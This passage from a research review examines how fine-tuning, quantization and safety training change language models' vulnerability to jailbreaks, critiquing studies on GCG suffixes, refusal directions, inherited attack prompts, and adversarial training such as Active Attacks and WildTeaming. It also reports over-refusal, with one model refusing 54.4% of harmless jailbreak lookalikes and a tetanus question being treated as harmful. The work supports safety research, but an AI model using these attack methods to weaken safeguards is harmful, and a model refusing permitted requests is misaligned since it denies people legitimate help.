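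A newer study, *Jagged Robustness* (2026), found the opposite effect at 4 bits, though with plain requests. Qwen3-4B answered 35.9% of 426 harmful requests at full precision and 44.1% at 4 bits. A suffix optimized to exploit the difference between the two versions widened the gap from 8.2 to 13.6 points, but mostly because the full-precision model refused more often. The 4-bit model's answer rate rose by only about two points.

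### Specialist training data

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning their own models. They used LoRA to tune Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, three specialist sets and two sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then attacked each model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ. All three use gradients to search for text that makes the model comply, so none deliberately combines strategies such as role-play and persuasion.

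The published success rates move in steps of 1.25 points, which is what a set of 80 prompts would produce. The appendix confirms this, with 12 prompts on drugs and chemicals, 21 on copyright, 16 on cybercrime, 17 on manipulation and 14 on other crimes. The percentages therefore convert into these numbers of successes:

| Training data | GCG, of 80 | AutoPrompt, of 80 | PEZ, of 80 | Average ASR | Plain requests answered |
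|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 11 | 17 | 17 | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 13 | 19 | 17 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 12 | 19 | 17 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Legal | 15 | 19 | 18 | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 19 | 18 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Harmful set 1 | 28 | 40 | 34 | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmful set 2 | 45 | 56 | 47 | 61.7% | 62.3% |

The harmful datasets clearly weakened the model. The evidence that the other four datasets did so is much weaker, because each increase was only zero to four prompts per attack. Even if four prompts changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. All four models fine-tuned on these datasets show a two-prompt rise under AutoPrompt, but they are all compared with the original model, so an unusually low score for that model would produce the same pattern.

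The change in attack success also varied by type of prompt. After legal training, GCG succeeded on three more copyright prompts, most of which ask for song lyrics or passages from books, and two more manipulation prompts, but one fewer cybercrime prompt. The net rise of four prompts is therefore little evidence of a broader loss of safeguards.

Pandey and colleagues ran two larger tests and found almost no change in attack success after ordinary fine-tuning. In the first, they sent each model 400 plain requests, and ordinary fine-tuning increased the number answered by at most three. In the second, they sent each model 280 fixed jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 42 times against the original model and 41 to 43 times against the four models with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 173 and 202 times against the two models trained on harmful data.

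PEZ gave similar results on two other models. After ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate rose from 23.0% to at most 24.0% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 21.3% to at most 22.5% on Falcon 7B. These scores are consistent with a set of 400 prompts, in which case the largest increases would be four prompts on Qwen and five on Falcon.

A weakness of the main test is that its attacks were not very effective even on the original model. Their average success rate was 18.8%, compared with 17.0% for plain requests, although the prompt sets differ. A stronger attacker might reveal a difference that these three did not.

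The paper also includes a stronger attack, which optimizes a soft prompt. It succeeded on 62.5% of prompts with the original model. Over the first 500 training steps, its success rate ranged from 57.5% to 71.3% on the models given ordinary fine-tuning and from 65.0% to 73.8% on the two trained on harmful data. This attack, which already works well on the original model, barely distinguishes the two groups, although plain requests distinguish them easily.

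The small effect of Alpaca is surprising, since the same dataset raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 16.1% in the 2023 tests. Pandey and colleagues used a newer model, changed fewer weights, and stopped training once the error on the data fell to a set level. They also used different requests and a different judge. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Which features of the data matter

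Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the training data that predict how vulnerable a model becomes. They measured 13 features, including text length, toxicity, sentiment and readability, and calculated how closely the datasets' ranking on each feature matched their ranking by attack success rate.

Six dataset features had a statistically significant correlation with attack success. Success rates were higher for datasets with longer answers (a correlation of 0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71) and more toxic answers (0.70). They were also higher when the prompts were more negative in tone or used more varied words, and when the answers used less varied words.

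This is weak evidence about any single feature, because there are only six datasets and the two harmful ones differ from the rest in many ways. The harmful sets' answers average 123 and 374 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 45 to 65 for the legal, engineering and Alpaca sets. Any feature that separates the harmful sets from the others will correlate with attack success, whether or not it has an effect. Some features also depend on each other. For example, long answers repeat more words, so their vocabulary looks less varied.

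The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The published p-values match a calculation with 18 data points, one for each pairing of a dataset with an attack. But three attacks on the same model are not three independent tests of its training data. With six data points, one per dataset, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even before correcting for the 13 features tested.

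A further analysis tests whether the features act by shifting the model's internal representations, and attributes 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity to such shifts. This estimate relies on the same six datasets and assumes that nothing else about them affects both the representations and the success rate, but the harmful answers could easily affect both. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by shortening the answers in a dataset without changing their content. Such tests could also cover features missing from the 13, such as how similar the data is to the model's original safety training.

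### How much scores vary by chance

Small differences between models are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data.

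The test consisted of 440 plain requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe instructions. Fraser and colleagues left out the benchmark's rephrased versions, which include persuasion techniques, so their results don't directly measure jailbreak success. A fine-tuned model judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request.

Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of both models with both datasets, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes through Dolly with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

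Some of this spread comes from randomness in the answers, because the test used a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and scores in this range, random answers alone would produce an average gap of at most about 4.6 points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The nine-point gap exceeds that, but it is also the largest gap Fraser and colleagues found. Their tests at a temperature of zero are clearer evidence that the seed affects scores, because scores still varied with the seed when the answers were not random.

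They also tested individual models five times each. The scores varied more for tuned models than for the originals. For example, one tuned Llama model refused a request for racist abuse on one try and complied on another. A single test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it usually is.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then used the same process to train it on those answers, whose content was not new to the model. The harmfulness score rose far less than with the datasets' original answers, and with Dolly it fell after the first pass. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or formats, not simply from further training.

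The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the releases without "Instruct" in their names, which have had no such training. If the test used those releases, part of the increase in attack success could come from learning to answer questions at all. The experiment with self-written answers wouldn't rule this out, because a model that is bad at answering questions would learn little from its own answers.

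GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became safer on average after tuning through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's log shows a check against its usage policies before it made the tuned model available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the service adds safeguards. The test can't separate the effect of any such safeguards from that of the data. The tuned model answered a smaller share of requests, but when it did answer requests for hate speech, some of its answers were more toxic than any from the original model.

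### Running attackers again on tuned models

The closest test of strategy-mixing attackers comes from a different team, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*. They tuned four models with LoRA on 2,000 examples from each of four tasks. For two of the models, they report the effect of ordinary tuning on 200 fixed jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Original | Summarization | News classification | Math | Question answering |
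|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.5% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

All eight attack success rates rose, by 4 to 15 points. This conflicts with the results of Pandey and colleagues, who tuned the same Llama model and found almost no change on their 280 fixed jailbreak prompts. The two studies used different training data, settings, prompts and judges, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Neither result is safe to generalize to all ordinary fine-tuning.

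The ASCENT study also ran four attackers from scratch on each model, with 313 goals. Two of them, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, can draw on several strategies. The other two were Rainbow Teaming and PAP, which uses persuasion. The table shows success rates after math training, averaged over the four models:

| Version of the models | TAP | PAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 38.8% | 29.4% | 59.1% |
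| Tuned with four existing protective methods | 55.5–57.5% | 39.4–43.5% | 32.6–34.2% | 59.7–62.7% |
| Tuned with ASCENT | 14.8% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 16.0% |

The four existing methods limit how far tuning can disturb a model's safeguards, but attack success still rose slightly in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. This consistent rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the comparisons for a given attacker share the same baseline.

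This test has no results for ordinary fine-tuning without protection, but the increase would probably have been larger in that case. On the fixed prompts, the protected versions of Llama and Qwen had success rates of 24.5% to 28.0% after math training, compared with 29.0% and 30.0% for the unprotected versions. Math was also among the less harmful of the four tasks, so attack success could be higher after training on summarization or news classification.

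ASCENT adds safety training to fine-tuning, so its low attack success rates don't describe ordinary fine-tuning. It estimates which small change to the weights would most improve a safety judge's score, and applies this change at regular intervals. Between these steps, it weakens the parts of the task training that would lower the score. Compared with ordinary tuning, the safety steps alone cut the success rate on the fixed prompts by an average of 13.4 points, and the full method cut it by 24.4.

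### A sound before-and-after test

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to design a better test:

1. Start from one known model and tune it several times with different random seeds. If possible, also tune a copy on the model's own answers, to show what the training process does without new content.
2. Run the original and tuned models with the same standing instructions, temperature, software and numerical precision, and sample several answers to each prompt.
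3. Send both the same plain requests, to find the goals that don't need a jailbreak.
4. Replay one fixed set of attacks on both.
5. Run the attacker from scratch on both, with the same attacker model, strategy library and query budget.
6. Use the same judge throughout, and have people check a sample of answers from each model, since a judge can make different errors on each.

None of the studies above does all of this. Fraser and colleagues provide the best estimates of random variation but do not test jailbreaks. The ASCENT study uses both replayed and fresh attacks, but it runs the fresh ones only on the original and protected models.

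Several seeds are worth the cost because repeated sampling can't replace them. If S is the number of tuned models and R is the number of times each one takes the test, the variance of the average score is

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(answers)/(S × R)

If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds and 2 points across repeated tests of one model, testing one tuned model five times gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Testing five tuned models once each gives a standard error of 1.6 points with the same number of tests, but takes five times as much training.

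The number of goals also affects how precisely a test measures the change in attack success. If 15% of goals change outcome after tuning and the net rise is 5 points, the standard error from the choice of goals is 4.3 points with 80 goals and 1.9 points with 400. The rise would be hard to distinguish from chance with 80 goals but fairly clear with 400.

A fair comparison requires replaying the same attacks on both the original and the tuned model. Suppose an attacker finds 100 prompts that each worked once on the original model. On a second try, 60 work on the original and 66 on the tuned model. Comparing 66 with the first 100 successes would make tuning look protective, even though the tuned model is slightly easier to attack. The prompts are also more likely to work on the original because the attacker adapted them to it. Adding attacks found on the tuned model, or using attacks found on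 an unrelated third model, reduces this bias.

Searching for new attacks on the tuned model is closer to what a real attacker would do than replaying old prompts, and it can lead to a different conclusion. If the old prompts stop working but a new search succeeds as often as before, tuning has only disrupted particular prompts. If the new search succeeds more often while the old prompts do no better, the tuned model has weaknesses that replaying the old prompts would not reveal.

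For an attacker such as MAD-MAX, the test should also record which strategies succeed, because fine-tuning could make a model more vulnerable to role-play and less vulnerable to disguised wording without changing the overall success rate. MAD-MAX's success rate on GPT-4o was close to its maximum, so a test on a similar target would need to allow far fewer queries or use harder goals to detect an increase.

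## What training data and model internals reveal about the shift

Testing a model before and after fine-tuning can show that its safety changed, but not how. Researchers have looked for the cause in the opening words of answers, the internal signals behind refusals, and the training data. Most of this work uses plain harmful requests, so it explains lost refusals better than changes in jailbreak success.

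### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the base model had to continue from the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. Training that changes only how answers begin can therefore make a model look safe.

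The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 63%. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.9%. Fine-tuning that raises the first factor to 0.3 then raises the product to 27%, even if the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful.

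Llama 2 seems close to this case. Its chat and base versions assign very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much more similar ones to later tokens. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. They trace this to how developers teach refusal. People don't write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for how it would continue a harmful opening.

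They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs these openings by accident. The chat model strongly favors openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on harmless requests, while responses in task data often start directly with the answer. This mismatch causes unusually large weight updates for the first tokens, which may also affect refusals. The timing fits this explanation. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, Llama 2's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. The explanation also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model tuned on its own answers lost little safety, since those answers keep their usual openings.

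Qi and colleagues then tested two remedies on Llama 2. One penalizes changes to the model's token probabilities, most heavily for the first five tokens. The other, called warm-up, raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after tuning:

| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
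| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Math | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

When the model was fine-tuned on summaries or database queries, warm-up alone prevented most of the damage. This suggests that large early updates were the main cause, but it doesn't show that the damage lies in the opening tokens. The penalty alone did nothing for summaries, perhaps because it has no effect until the model has begun to change. The results for harmful examples better support the opening-token explanation, because the penalty helped a great deal and warm-up didn't help.

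To give Llama 2 deeper safeguards, Qi and colleagues trained it on 256 harmful requests, about half the time with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After tuning on SAMSum, this model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary chat version. Some of the gain may come from the extra safety training itself rather than its depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the general picture. In that study, safety training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of an answer.

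A model's activations can carry information about harm that its output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test that interrupts an answer partway through with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly the activations at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. Safety training may therefore have a shallow effect on the output but a deeper one on what the model represents.

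### Refusal directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the activations behind refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one refusal direction, the same difference in average activations that Ball and colleagues used to study suffixes. Erasing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

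Attack prompts can suppress the same refusal direction. On a small Qwen model, an adversarial suffix lowered the direction's activation on harmful requests to about the level seen on harmless ones, while random text of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model, so other attack strategies may work differently.

They did not test ordinary fine-tuning. If refusal depends heavily on one direction, a small change to the weights could plausibly weaken refusal, but that doesn't show that training on summaries or math weakens it.

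Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, with the directions for safety refusals closer to each other than to those for refusals based on a missing ability. But steering the model along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, and each type also has some of its own.

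*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two other replies. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Fine-tuning could thus blur the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or preserve it but weaken its link to refusal. Measuring both directions before and after tuning would help distinguish these cases. Both cases are compatible with the explanation based on opening words, because Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, where activations determine how the answer begins.

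### Harmless examples that weaken safeguards

Neither account explains why some harmless data do more damage than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on sets of 100 examples and then sent it 520 plain harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to none of them. It gave harmful answers to 13.0% after training on random Alpaca examples, and to 71.0% after training on harmless Alpaca examples whose activations most resembled those of harmful examples. Training on openly harmful data produced a rate of 65.8%.

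Many of the selected examples were lists or math questions. To test the effect of format, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random set as lists, and the harmful-answer rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Unlike Pandey and colleagues' correlations, this test changes one feature of the data and keeps the questions the same. He and colleagues suggest that such data may shift the model's opening from an apology to "1.", which would fit the account based on opening words.

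The training procedure matters too. In the same study, fine-tuning on 100 random math problems from the GSM8K dataset raised the rate to 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across five runs. Qi and colleagues tuned the same model on GSM8K and measured only 3.3%. They used a lower learning rate, larger batches, different harmful requests and a different judge, so the harm a dataset does may depend heavily on the setup.

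### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, examined whether safeguards weaken more when the tuning data resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team trained its own chat models from Llama 2 and Gemma 2:

1. They took 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers and ranked them by how closely their activations matched those of the task data.
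2. They trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar or a random selection of these examples, using either 1,000 or 5,000 of them alongside 52,000 ordinary instructions.
3. They tuned each model on the task data and measured how often it gave harmful answers to plain requests.

The models compared for a task all receive the same task data, so differences between tasks can't explain the results.

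The paper reports a difference of up to 10.33 percentage points. This matches the result for Llama 2 13B with 5,000 safety examples. After SAMSum tuning, that model gave harmful answers to 80.33% of requests if the safety data were similar and 70.00% if they were dissimilar. Without an added defense, dissimilar safety data gave the safer model in all 16 comparisons across the two ordinary tasks, four models and two dataset sizes, by 1 to 20 points. With harmful tuning data, similar safety data gave the safer model in one comparison.

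The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size. Part of the 10.33-point gap probably existed before the task training, since Llama 2 13B's average rates were already 16.67% with similar safety data and 10.33% with dissimilar data. Overlap between the two safety sets would narrow the gap, because two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226. The amount of safety data also mattered, since the same model's rate after SAMSum tuning was 53.33% with all 7,774 examples, well below the rate for either set of 5,000.

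He and colleagues' results also show that "similarity" can mean different things. Their second method used gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. Alpaca examples with gradients closer to those of refusals than to those of harmful answers did little damage. Hsiung and colleagues compared activations instead, and found more damage when task data resembled refusal examples. The two measures can disagree. On GSM8K, the examples that He and colleagues' activation method ranked as least harmful produced a rate of 47.3%, compared with 18.3% for those it ranked as most harmful.

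### Whether old attacks survive tuning

In *One Leak Away*, Tan and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned model inherits the weaknesses of the released model it came from. They tuned eight safety-trained chat models on five ordinary tasks each, then tested the tuned models with GCG prompts developed on the original models. The prompts generally worked best on tuned versions of the model they were developed on. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that attack strength predicts transfer better when the models are similar.

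The published transfer rate is the share of all prompts that work on both the original and the tuned version. Dividing it by the success rate on the original gives the approximate share of working prompts that survived tuning:

| Released model | GCG on original | Same prompts work on both | Share surviving | New GCG search on tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 47.4% |
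| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 70.2% |

Many individual prompts stopped working after tuning, although some might also have failed on a second try against the original models. But a new search with this attack succeeded about as often on the tuned models as on the originals, with an average difference of 1.8 points, so tuning didn't make the models much harder or easier to break this way.

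The tuned versions also kept refusing nearly all plain harmful requests, which seems to conflict with other studies in which tuning weakened refusals. He and colleagues used requests from the same benchmark and measured a rate of 34.6% after one pass through Alpaca. Tan and colleagues also made one pass, but with a learning rate one-fifth of He and colleagues' default. Lighter training could plausibly explain the difference, since warm-up alone prevented much of the damage in Qi and colleagues' tests. However, the studies used different judges, and none varied the learning rate while measuring both refusals and whether old attacks still worked.

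Tan and colleagues tested whether the original model's activations predict which attack prompts still work after fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations, on results from four tuned versions and used it to predict results on a fifth. For Llama 2 7B, the probe's accuracy was around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer onward. It was this accurate even when the fifth version was tuned for math and the others were not.

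A prompt counted as transferable only if it worked on both the original model and the tuned version. If the data included prompts that failed on the original, part of the probe's accuracy could have come from predicting which prompts worked on the original. The result is therefore good evidence that the original's activations help predict which attacks will work on tuned versions, but weaker evidence that they contain separate information about whether a successful attack will still work after tuning.

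Tan and colleagues used the probe to guide a new attack, which succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of goals on average, depending on the original model. Two people checked 50 of its successes on a tuned Llama 2 and judged 37 to be specific, usable harmful answers and 13 to be vague or incomplete. Further preference training after tuning lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 to 13 points.

### A defense against inherited attacks

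In the PGP-Guard defense, the company secretly reorders some of the released model's internal units and rescales numbers in its attention layers. It makes matching changes elsewhere to cancel the effect on the output, then tunes this altered copy.

PGP-Guard reduced the new attack's average success rate to between 16.4% and 33.8% across the eight models. The best existing defense for each model left it at 47.4% to 66.8%. PGP-Guard had little effect on ordinary performance. Math accuracy was 29.3% with the defense and 28.3% without it, while the share of valid code fell by three to four percentage points on two programming tasks. Attackers who guessed at the secret changes did not get a success rate above 38.1% in ten tries per model.

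Tan and colleagues attribute the protection to the altered internal representations, but this explanation is incomplete. As in Gupta and colleagues' proof, the same prompts work on both copies before tuning, so the protection must arise during tuning. Reordering units shouldn't affect tuning, because training would make the same changes to the same units in their new positions. Rescaling could, since it alters how much each weight update changes the output. Testing reordering and rescaling separately would show whether rescaling is responsible.

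The defense is designed to stop no-box attackers who prepare prompts on the released model, so the tuned model may not resist a new search for attack prompts.

### Inherited and added weaknesses

A tuned model can keep old weaknesses and gain new ones, but most tests detect only one of these effects. Tan and colleagues' transfer rate excludes prompts that failed on the original model, so it can't detect new weaknesses. Tests that use plain requests usually start from a model that refuses almost everything, so nearly all the successes after tuning are new.

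If a share *a* of prompts works before tuning, a share *s* of those survives, and a share *n* of the others begins to work, then

success rate after tuning = a × s + (1 − a) × n

In the ASCENT study, 48 of 200 fixed jailbreak prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B before tuning, and 78 worked after it was tuned for news classification. At least 30 of those 78 successes must be new, even if all 48 earlier prompts still worked. If only half of them still worked, which is within the range for Tan and colleagues' GCG prompts, 54 would be new. Measuring the actual number would require trying each prompt several times on both models, because answers vary by chance.

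## Attack success after training on attacks and across model updates

Developers also fine-tune models on the attacks that red teaming finds, so that those attacks stop working. This safety fine-tuning is usually effective against attacks like those in the training data, but its effect on other attacks varies much more.

### From successful attacks to training data

In the simplest version, the developer pairs each attack with a refusal and trains the model to give it. Lee and colleagues had the target model write the refusals. They sampled 1,024 prompts from an attacker, sent each one to the target with an instruction to refuse, and trained the target to give the same answers without the instruction. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written refusals, because it can reward the model for any answer that resists the attack.

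After training, "attack success rate" can refer to at least four things: success with the training attacks, with new prompts from the same attacker, with prompts from a different attacker, or with a new search against the tuned model. Pooling them can be misleading. Suppose training on role-play attacks reduces their success rate to 1%, while attacks with disguised wording still succeed 40% of the time. A test with 450 role-play prompts and 50 disguised ones would give a success rate of 4.9%, but an attacker who disguises the wording would succeed about eight times as often.

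### Cross-attack tables

A cross-attack table keeps these results apart. In this invented example, a developer tunes one copy of a model on attacks from method A and another on attacks from method B, then tests both copies with new prompts from each method:

| Target | Success of A's attacks | Success of B's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% |
| Tuned on A | 2% | 45% |
| Tuned on B | 10% | 3% |

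Each copy resists the method it trained on, so the 2% and 3% are little help in judging which training data is better. Training on A lowered B's success rate from 60% to 45%, while training on B lowered A's from 80% to 10%. B therefore provides better training data, even though A succeeds more often on the original model. The comparison needs the row for the original model because, without it, the 10% could reflect either good training or weak attacks.

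Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma 2B, each on attacks from a different attacker, and then attacked the copies. The copy tuned on attacks from their full GFlowNet method resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other five copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed.

This supports training on GFlowNet attacks, but some of the data from the other attackers was of little use for training, since one had found no successful prompts and another had written almost the same prompt every time. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having varied attacks and how much came from having attacks that work.

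### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* builds safety training into the search. AUTO-RT's second-round test measures how well an attacker copes after a defense, and Active Attacks uses a similar change in the target to push the attacker toward new prompts:

1. A GFlowNet attacker trains against the target, and the program saves the prompts that a classifier counts as successful.
2. At a set interval, the target trains to refuse all the prompts saved so far. Those prompts now earn the attacker little reward.
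3. The program returns the attacker to its original weights and clears its recent experience, so that it doesn't keep trying its old favorites. The next round then begins.

Variety stopped rising after about five rounds. A final attacker then learns to imitate the successful prompts from all the rounds, and the final safety training also uses all of them. For a small Qwen model, retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

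The table shows average attack success on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, over three runs each. "GFlowNet" is Lee and colleagues' full method.

| Target tuned on attacks from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO with novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
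| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GFlowNet's attacks succeeded more often than those from Active Attacks on the original models, but less often on models that had been trained on REINFORCE or PPO attacks. Testing only the original models would have favored GFlowNet, even though it was less useful for finding what safety training had missed.

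The paper reports a gain of more than 400 times over GFlowNet, which is the ratio of two success rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy tuned on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy tuned on prompts from Active Attacks. If each run used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07% is about two successes across three runs, and one more success would have cut the gain to about 320 times. The 31.28% rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points across runs.

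Averaged over the four models, the two rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. The difference in percentage points varies less than the ratio, ranging from 24 to 31 across the models, and still strongly favors Active Attacks.

Training on prompts found with the small Qwen model also helped protect nine other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. After these models trained on data from Active Attacks, between 0.7% and 2.5% of the test attacks succeeded. With GFlowNet's data, the range was 0.3% to 43.9%. However, the test attacks came from attackers trained on the small model, so a new search against the larger models could find weaknesses that the small one doesn't have.

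Some of the prompts counted as attacks are harmless. The published examples for Active Attacks span six of the classifier's 11 categories of harm, while those for each earlier method fall into only one. But the example for one of those six categories is a question about the preferred treatment for tetanus, which the classifier treats as harmful specialist advice. Training a model to refuse this question makes it less useful without making it safer. The paper checks for side effects with six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

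### WildTeaming's data and harmless lookalikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* measures this drawback directly. It uses WildTeaming to build a training set of about 262,000 prompts, pairing harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The set has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, harmful requests rewritten with two to seven random strategies, and harmless requests rewritten in the same way.

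The team then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples that contained no refusals. Some runs also included safety data. The full mixture had 200,000 safety examples, 50,000 of each of four kinds. The outside jailbreaks in the table are human-written templates that did not come from WildTeaming.

| Safety data | Success of plain requests | Success of WildTeaming's held-out attacks | Success of outside jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
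|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

Training on all four kinds of data cut attack success to about a fortieth of its original level for WildTeaming's own attacks, but only to about a fifth for outside jailbreaks. WildTeaming kept its test prompts out of training but made them with the same procedure as the training prompts, so holding out prompts is a weaker test than using attacks from another source.

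Training only on harmful prompts gave the lowest success rate for WildTeaming's attacks, at 0.2%. However, the model also refused 54.4% (136 of 250) of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to refuse the style of an attack as well as its content. The problem barely showed on the plain harmless prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, where this model refused 10.0% and the model trained on all four kinds of prompts refused 8.8%.

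The harmless examples may also have helped the model resist unfamiliar attacks, since outside jailbreaks succeeded 36.7% of the time without them and 14.0% with them. One possible reason is that a model can't learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by style if both use the same strategies. The amount of data could also matter. The whole set contains only about 133,000 harmful prompts, so the harmful-only mixture must have had fewer distinct safety examples than the full one.

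### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI trained on attacks at a much larger scale by including prompt injections from GPT-Red in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from this training altogether.

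| Test | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 50% to 89% resisted |
| New GPT-Red search in scenarios from a public competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replay of human attacks from that competition | All resisted, after correction of one grading error |

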